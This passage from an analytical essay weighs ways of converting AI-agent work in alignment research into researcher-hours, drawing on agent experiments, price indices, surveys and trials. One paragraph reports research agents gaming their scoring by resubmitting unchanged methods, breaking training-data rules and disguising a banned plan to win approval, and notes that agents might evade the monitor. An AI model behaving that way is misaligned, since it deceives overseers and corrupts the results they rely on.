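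The main results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers scored one team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it, respectively. People had selected the benchmarks and inspected samples from each by hand before the agents started, so part of the credit for the main results belongs to human work.

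Anthropic claims in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the full study's appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The automatic check let these drops through because, with only a few hundred test questions, it catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but a drop with all ten methods probably isn't. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the study, claims only that the methods largely preserve capability, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably".

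After the runs, the researchers used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the agents' records. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 trajectories (the records of single attempts), or 2.4%, which they excluded. In most cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, they broke the rules on training data or disguised a banned plan to get it approved. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor relied on what the agents' records showed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

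The study also includes a trial on a much more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favors the agent, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit while Anthropic's training presumably had many other goals. Even so, this is the best sign so far that agents can do useful alignment work on commercial models.

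### The comparison with human researchers

To get a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 written proposals covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

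Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score, while the agents could revise their methods after every attempt. The geometric mean added to the researchers' disadvantage, since a proposal scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark, and its author had no chance to fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

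The agents' figure is also the highest score among roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value by chance.

In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on which results are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%. But the agents' average includes only the winner of each run, while the researchers' average includes every proposal. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method is ahead by 20%.

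The agents' cost of $4 an hour covers inference but not the GPUs on which they trained their models. At that rate, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one eight-hour proposal from a researcher, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200. A laboratory that already has the benchmarks and the GPUs can therefore have agents develop and test a method for less than it would pay a researcher for an untested proposal. It is unclear whether researchers would have kept up with the agents if they had had the same scoring service and several days to use it. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than the ones they recruited.

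Human ideas didn't help the agents much either. The team ran 30 searches that each started from a researcher's proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. In April, by contrast, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a great deal, even when it was as vague as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of only about three times the human baseline. The benefit may have come more from having the agents explore different ideas than from the quality of the suggestions. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

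### Diminishing returns within a run

An hour of agent work late in a run raised the score much less than an hour near the start. In the August study, the best score typically reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The last benchmark gains may also have added little to safety. In the Petri audit for deception, a method from mid-leaderboard did as well as the winning one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat this as a question for further work.

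In one of the longest runs, twelve agents spent a week fixing ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They submitted the best acceptable version 80 hours before the end. The remaining 112 submissions, which took up to 960 agent-hours, brought no acceptable improvement. Twelve submissions during the week scored higher, but all of them made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

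Agent-hours are therefore a poor unit unless one knows how long the agents had already been working on the problem. A laboratory can easily leave agents running after they have stopped finding anything, and if every hour is valued equally, those hours will count as research.

### Results from other laboratories

Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, but it seems that no one has independently replicated either. Two researchers, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, worked on both, and Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so outside confirmation would be useful.

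In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory automated the search for safety-training recipes. In each round, their system attacks the current model with several jailbreaking methods and collects the attacks that succeed. It then runs small trials that pair a source of attacks with a published training method, and trains the model at full scale with the most promising combinations. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer and still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as before.

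The researchers tried this on four models and tested them with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in the training. The attack's average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. It succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models they tested for comparison.

This supports the general finding that automated search can improve safety when there is a score to improve. It is weaker evidence that agents can invent methods, because the Shanghai system mostly selects, combines and tunes techniques from a menu that people had written. Chen's agents wrote their own training programs, but even they stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on one published technique.

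### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led group tested agents on research that has no score (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question, which is close to alignment, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from ordinary machine learning, was how to detect when a model for tables of data is facing data unlike the data it was designed to handle.

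For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time and web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in rejecting the work.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with little human help beyond setting up accounts and repairing one software bug. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

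The agents handled setbacks poorly. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no good detector existed. Its human reviewer objected that a few failed attempts don't show that success is impossible. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

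Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as Chen and colleagues, so the model is unlikely to explain the difference. The feedback seems a better explanation. When one of Chen's agents gave up on a good idea too early, it did little harm, because four others were searching and the leaderboard showed which ideas worked. Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment had been a fair test. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each time they wrongly gave up on one, they were left with a less interesting one.

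Two papers are a small sample, and only one of them has much to do with alignment. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they have released the reviews, and they saw many of the same failures when they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. They plan further tests with stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may not hold for long.

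The agents in these runs did tasks that would have kept a research engineer busy for some time, but they produced very little finished research. This makes their labor hard to count, because the total depends on whether tasks or finished research is measured.

### Writing the benchmarks

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents could also write good benchmarks, they could turn open-ended problems into gradable ones themselves.

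*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having an agent built on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for research agents. In each of ten rounds, the agent wrote ten tasks, saw how other models did on them and revised them. A separate language model checked for tasks that were hard only because they were broken. The table shows how four models scored when the agent worked alone and when it worked with human direction on a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' objections. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

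| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Working alone, the agent wrote tasks that nearly all current models could solve, and a benchmark that easy is almost useless for research. A one-sentence brief helped little with three of the four models, but detailed instructions roughly halved their scores.

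The first row comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, and the last row includes source material that a person selected, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. Scores on a second benchmark changed much less, with Opus 5 scoring 90.7 after a one-sentence brief and 84.4 after detailed instructions. The cleanest evidence comes from a third benchmark, for which Li and colleagues split a run halfway through and gave human guidance to only one branch. The guided branch ended up with the harder benchmark. They expect the need for guidance to shrink as models improve.

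None of these benchmarks measured alignment failures, but writing tests for deception probably takes skills similar to those needed to write them. So for now, the supply of problems that agents can work on seems to depend on people. One more researcher who writes good benchmarks could give hundreds of agents useful work.

### Work that no experiment has covered

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive if the model later went through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. They also list kinds of failure they did not test. Some have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so one trial would take days instead of half an hour, and a search through 150 methods would be impractical.

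These experiments don't cover a large part of the field, including the non-technical portion, which is nearly half of McAleese's count. Nobody has a good estimate of how much technical research can be graded by outcome. Kirgis and colleagues say the same about AI development in general.

The plan many people have for automated alignment also ends in a task without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which each generation of agents works with human researchers to figure out how to align the next. Each step ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly working toward its own goals. Agents could help gather evidence for the estimate, which could include benchmark results, but no one has an answer key for the estimate itself. Chen and colleagues cite the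 paper's warning that flawed human judgment could let an agent's errors pass unnoticed on this kind of work.

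## Converting by price and by running time

Assessing what agent research achieved takes judgment, but invoices and logs already record its cost and running time. Three conversions use only inputs of this kind. Wage parity divides spending on agents by a researcher's wage. Clock parity counts an agent-hour as a researcher-hour. A capacity estimate divides an organization's computing power by the amount one agent needs. None of them accounts for what the agents produced. For the same hour of work, wage parity and clock parity can differ by a factor of more than 37.

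### Wage parity

If an agent-hour costs p and a researcher's hour costs w, wage parity sets the conversion rate r at p/w. An organization that spends $1.5 million a year on agents, with researchers at $150 an hour, gets credit for 10,000 researcher-hours, or about 5 FTE.

Economists measure research effort in a similar way. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. They often had figures for research spending but not for the number of researchers, so they divided the spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get what they called the effective number of researchers. For computer chips, this number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years.

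The spending covered equipment and materials as well as salaries. As the OECD explains in a discussion of the paper, the result is the number of scientists the money could employ if all of it went on hiring them, which is not a headcount. Bloom and colleagues had a theoretical reason for dividing the whole sum by the wage. In the growth model they were testing, research spending Z makes technology T grow at a rate g:

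g = αZ/T = (αw/T) × (Z/w)

where α is a constant. In steady growth, wages rise in step with technology, so αw/T doesn't change and a constant Z/w should produce constant growth. Spending alone would be misleading because it rises as a country gets richer, even if the country devotes the same share of its income to research.

With this method, better equipment never counts as more effort. If a laboratory's microscopes become twice as good for the same money, Z/w does not change, and any extra discoveries show up as higher research productivity. This is appropriate for studying productivity but poorly suited to measuring neglectedness, because an opportunity that an agent has used up is gone however little the work cost.

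Wage parity does measure what an organization gave up to run its agents. It works well for showing how a funder divided its budget, because the funder can compare the 5 FTE with the salaries it paid in the same year.

### Clock parity

Clock parity sets r at 1 and needs only the logs. One agent running without a break works 168 hours a week, so it counts as 4.2 FTE. The same agent counts as 0.11 FTE under wage parity, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported for their agents.

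The main problem is that the amount of work an agent does in an hour can vary. If a provider serves the same model twice as fast, an agent may finish the same job in half the time, and clock parity then counts half as much labor. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of an AI system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Clock parity would count these copies as a million workers, while adjusting for thinking speed would give 50 million.

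Running time also includes time that agents spend waiting. In the August experiment, the team working on deception submitted 163 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on a GPU. That makes about 80 hours of training within at most 240 agent-hours. Each agent waited for one method's score before proposing the next, so the agents probably spent a third of their running time waiting for models to train. Faster GPUs would have reduced the agent-hours without changing the research.

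Clock parity is therefore unsuitable for comparing budgets and, on its own, of little help in planning capacity. Agent-hours are still worth recording because any better value of r has to be multiplied by them.

### The April run converted

The April 2026 run by Wen and colleagues shows how far apart these numbers can be.

| Work | Calculation | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, clock parity | 800 agent-hours × 1 | 800 |
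| Agents, wage parity on the full cost | $18,000 / $150 | 120 |
| Agents, wage parity at $4 an hour | 800 × $4 / $150 | 21 |
| Two researchers | 2 people × 7 days × 8 hours | 112 |

The eight-hour day is an assumption, since Wen and colleagues give only the number of days. The 120 and the 112 are close because the agents' bill was close to what two researchers' time would have cost, which is $16,800 at $150 an hour. They don't show that the agents and the people did about the same amount of work.

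Even as a cost comparison, this isn't quite fair, because the agents' $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, includes model training, while the 112 hours leave out whatever the two researchers spent on GPUs. The $4 rate covers only inference, so it is the better price for labor. But it comes from a different experiment with a newer model, so the 21 hours only roughly indicate what the April agents' inference would have cost.

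An agent-hour that costs $4 counts as 1 researcher-hour when converted by running time, and as 0.027 when its cost is divided by a researcher's hourly wage. At $22, the second figure is 0.15. Much of the difference between the two published rates may come from what they include, so the fall from $22 in April to $4 in August doesn't necessarily mean that agents became 80% cheaper.

### Capacity estimates

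A capacity estimate starts from hardware. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, October 2025) gives one based on GPT-5. It counts in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common AI chip, for running models. Allowing for idle time, those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day.
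2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's message traffic gave about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.
3. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
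4. One of GPT-5's tokens may be worth less than one of a person's. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate a person's working day is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the last two steps, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They also divided OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gave only about 100,000 workers.

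Most of this spread comes from deciding what counts as a person's day of work, so better data on chips would not narrow it much. Denain and colleagues also stress that the 7 million could work only on tasks that AI systems can already do.

Measuring capacity in agents instead of workers avoids the comparison with people, but the result depends on which part of the hardware sets the limit. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that summarizes its reports, gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based on the wrong measure would be badly off within two years.

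These estimates are useful for planning. A laboratory that intends to give 5% of its chips to alignment agents can work out how many agents it could run, and so how many benchmarks and human reviewers it will need. But the same chips also serve customers, so estimating safety labor from capacity requires knowing what share of the chips runs research agents and what share of those agents works on safety. Adding the 7 million, or any fixed fraction of it, to R would count capacity as completed work.

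### What falling prices do to wage parity

Under wage parity, an agent-hour that costs $4 counts as 96 seconds of a researcher's time. If the same work cost 40% less a year later, it would count as 58 seconds, and at a thirteenth of the original price it would count as 7. A funder who tracked the field this way would see AI labor shrinking and safety becoming more neglected, even though agents were still running the same experiments. An organization that kept its agent budget constant and got thirteen times as much work for it would report no change in AI labor.

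Both of those price falls come from published estimates, which span an even wider range. The smallest estimate is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *The plunging price of thought* (Luke Emberson and David Roodman, Epoch AI, September 2026) both track the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, covers coding tasks, including unusual machine-learning problems on which models write code and revise it after feedback. Among the four sources, this one is the closest to what research agents do.

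| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own list price per token | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Cost of a given score on coding tasks | About 64-fold |

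Better chips can account for only a small part of the larger falls, since chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

The estimates conflict less than they appear to. Zhu's covers all the models on sale with benchmark scores, while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model at each score and account for how many tokens it uses. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from their report. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models reached a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004. To save that much, a user would have to keep switching to the cheapest model that was good enough, and Emberson and Roodman accept that real users don't. Developers may also train models specifically for such tests. The decline in cost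 also slows, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter two years later.

The agents in the April and August experiments ran mostly on very capable recent models, so their costs are probably closer to Zhu's figures than to Emberson and Roodman's. In Zhu's data the average list price rose by about 7% a year, and the whole quality-adjusted decline came from new models that were more capable but sold at similar prices. A laboratory that upgrades with every release might therefore keep paying $4 for an agent-hour and get more work out of it each time. Labor measured by wage parity or clock parity would then stay flat while the work grew. Falling prices are part of a larger problem, which is that neither method registers improvements in the agents.

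List prices are also an odd basis for counting labor at the companies that set them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. If a company values its own agents at list price, a price cut aimed at a competitor immediately reduces the measured labor of its safety team, even if its agents do the same work.

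### Three possible corrections

#### A fixed base-year price

The simplest correction is to value every agent-hour at the price of one chosen year. With a base price of $4, an agent-hour always counts as 0.027 researcher-hours, so price cuts no longer shrink the total.

This amounts to clock parity multiplied by a constant that depends on the base year. If the same work had cost thirteen times as much a year earlier, a base price from that year would be $52 and r would be 0.35. The growth rate doesn't depend on the base year, but it measures only growth in running time, so an hour of a model released in 2028 would count the same as an hour of Opus 4.8. The method is good enough for following one kind of agent over a year or so, but a plain count of agent-hours would show the same thing.

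#### A quality-adjusted price

A quality-adjusted index tries to deal with better agents as well as cheaper ones. Zhu first combines thousands of benchmark scores into one capability number, θ, for each model. A regression then explains the log of each model's list price by its capability and the month:

log(price) = constant + β × θ + month effect

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for extra capability, and the month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. In Zhu's main estimate, list prices added 0.07 a year to the log price and rising capability subtracted 0.58. The net fall of 0.51 is a price drop of about 40% a year. Dividing agent spending by such an index gives what the same work would have cost in the base year.

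The estimate of the yearly fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when the panel first included prices for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The capability scale is also a problem, because an index depends on how much better one model is than another, and a correct ranking doesn't show that. Zhu found signs that models may have seen some of the test questions during training, and removed six suspect benchmarks as a check. The ranking of the models hardly changed. But when Zhu took the capability scores at face value, the yearly fall in log price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38.

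A budget of $1 million spent one year after the base year is worth $1.7 million at base-year prices on Zhu's main estimate and $13 million on Epoch AI's. After two years, the figures are $2.8 million and $169 million. A quality-adjusted price is the right kind of correction for comparing agent budgets across years, but for now it gives only a very wide range. The correction also assumes that research ability rises with benchmark scores, and neither index includes a test of that assumption.

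#### The cost of a completed task

The third correction replaces the price of tokens with the cost of completing a task. If it costs C dollars for an agent to complete a task that would take a person h hours, then Z dollars of agent spending completes Z/C tasks and is worth (Z/C) × h researcher-hours. If tasks become half as expensive, C and Z both halve for the same work, so the measured labor stays the same.

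Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to run on a software task that takes a person an hour. If researchers cost $150 an hour, wage parity counts that task as 24 seconds to 4 minutes of work, while the task-based method counts it as an hour.

Public data can't yet support a price index of this kind. Zhu tried to build one in three versions. Two rose and one fell, and all three had intervals that included no change. Zhu had token counts from only one round of measurement, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The paper's first version also reported a per-task result, which Zhu later withdrew for lack of evidence. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure includes token use, but its "tasks" are test questions and puzzles. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's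 cost frontier.

A laboratory could do better with its own records if it logged the tokens used, the cost and the checked outcome of every task, month by month. It could then compare agents with new hires on routine work such as reproducing a published result. But it would still need an estimate of h for each kind of task, which does not depend on prices. It would also need to agree on what counts as completed. For example, the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to work on open-ended questions each finished a paper, but expert reviewers rejected both.

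## Converting by what the work achieves

Price and running time don't reflect improvements in the agents because neither depends on what the agents produce. Three other conversions are based on output. Task time credits an agent with the hours a skilled person would have needed for the same tasks. Uplift multiplies the human headcount by the gain in each person's output. Result parity is the number of hours people would have needed to reach the same result. All three depend on knowing how people would have done without the agents, which gets harder to determine as fewer people work without AI.

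### Task time

METR publishes the best-known measurements of task time. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in a set, then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon is not itself a conversion rate, because converting also requires a list of the tasks that agents completed and the human time for each.

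Agents get far more credit under task time than under wage parity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. At that price, a ten-hour task counts as 18 minutes under wage parity.

Few organizations know how long people would take on their agents' actual tasks, so a language model often makes the estimate. In a February analysis, METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time each person had spent gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13. On 34 test cases, the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human estimates, and most were too high.

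Epoch AI adapted the method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. The three judge models ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The choice of judge alone could therefore more than double the agents' share of R.

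### Work nobody would have paid for

Task time overstates labor when agents do work that people would never have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counted by task time, this is four FTE-years in one month, or 48 FTE for that month. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. They were clearly useful, but probably not worth four years of an engineer's time.

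A May note by METR (2026) explains the bias with a simple example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours. There are three ways to measure the gain:

- The old list of work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
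- The new list would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by 41%.

Task time uses the new list, so it gives the highest gain of the three. The gap widens as AI's effect becomes more uneven. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67%, 200% and 124% respectively. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the ordering from a model in which people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge what AI is good for.

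METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. One METR employee reviewed eight pull requests from the transcript study and found that 3.5 of them were Cadillac tasks, which accounted for 47% of the estimated human time.

Anthropic's estimates of time saved per conversation have a subtler version of the problem. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude cut the time for the tasks people brought to it by 80%, which makes them five times as fast. They matched those tasks to categories covering about 11% of work by wages, and calculated a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. METR objects that the categories are broad. Claude may write a memo five times as fast when someone gives it all the source material, but many memos in the same category don't start with that material in hand.

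The August alignment experiment shows how large the bias could be for research agents. The team working on deception submitted 163 methods in at most 240 agent-hours. If a person would have needed eight hours to develop each one, task time gives 1,304 researcher-hours, or a conversion rate r of 5.4. But a person would have had to be more selective, and trying only the 20 most promising methods would have taken 160 hours, giving an r of 0.67. Both the eight hours and the 20 methods are assumptions, but assumptions like these are unavoidable whenever agents search by trying many things.

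### Failed attempts

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and half of the attempts succeed. Counting every attempt would give 800 hours, but the agents completed only 400 hours' worth of work. If a person spends an hour checking each attempt, the net gain is 300 hours. The headcount already includes the checker's hours, so 300 is the number to add to it. At a success rate of 12.5%, checking would take as much time as the agents saved.

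Even 300 hours may be too high. METR's judge estimated the time an engineer would need without AI, whereas R compares agents with researchers who have today's AI tools. If those tools double a researcher's output, a person could now do the 50 successful tasks in 200 hours, and the net gain after 100 hours of checking would be only 100 hours.

Success rates also have to match the length of the tasks. Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude in November 2025 and found that it succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths and succeeds at 90% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the eight-hour tasks and 20% of the 40-hour tasks. The completed tasks would have taken a human 9 + 40 + 80 = 129 hours. Applying the overall success rate of 53% to all 490 hours would give 261 hours, about twice as much.

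Failure is harder to define in research. If an agent runs a sound experiment and the idea doesn't work, the task succeeded, because other researchers can now rule the idea out. A human researcher gets full credit in R for weeks spent this way. But if the code was broken or the test was unfair, the question is still open and the agent should get no credit. Someone has to tell these cases apart, and METR's judge tended to count a session as a success whenever the user closed it without complaining.

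### What staff report about uplift

Measuring uplift doesn't require a list of tasks. If AI multiplies the average researcher's output by U, then H researchers do the work of U × H researchers without AI. This total replaces the separate count of agents.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. If the same were true across the safety field, its 1,100 people would produce as much as 4,400 without AI. Anthropic found the answers plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

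The wording of Anthropic's surveys was meant to exclude Cadillac tasks, but it may not have done so. METR suspects that respondents think of the tasks they do now, which would raise their estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

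METR's survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR could not check most answers against actual output. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had guessed in an earlier METR experiment.

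METR had also criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic relied on in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This is a different question from uplift, but many of the objections apply to both. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to help rule out a dangerous level of capability. It followed up with the five people who initially gave a higher answer, but not with the others.

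One of the five never directly answered the question. In its May summary, METR said Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. The March poll had a much larger sample, but this doesn't help if most people overestimate.

Multiplying by a headcount also requires the mean uplift, not the median. If three researchers have uplifts of 1.5, 2 and 10, they do the work of 13.5 people, but multiplying the median by three gives only six. The mean, however, depends heavily on the few people with the largest and least believable answers.

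### What trials and company records show

The guesses METR's staff had in mind came from its randomized trial of early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about today's agents, but it shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

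METR (2026) later published a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too small. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several tasks at once also found it hard to report how long each one took.

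Company records can cover people who would never join such a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. Other things also changed at the company over that period, so the paper compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Its main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold.

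Even that number is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The 1.46 also reflects the level of use in April 2026. The simplest model gives an average gain of 42% over the whole period, while two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started give 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues argue that those two methods understate gains that grow with experience.

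Some of the gain meant more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target. But as He and colleagues say, none of this shows how much the added code was worth.

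The company also put no limit on developers' use of AI tools, which made gains more likely there. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12%, not clearly different from zero, in older ones. Safety researchers often write new experimental code, so their gain could be closer to 44%, but they also spend time on work that produces no code.

### More code and more research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who presents the analysis as his own opinion, worked out what it could mean for research. Let M be the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If nothing else they do gets faster, a standard economic model gives

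U = M^β.

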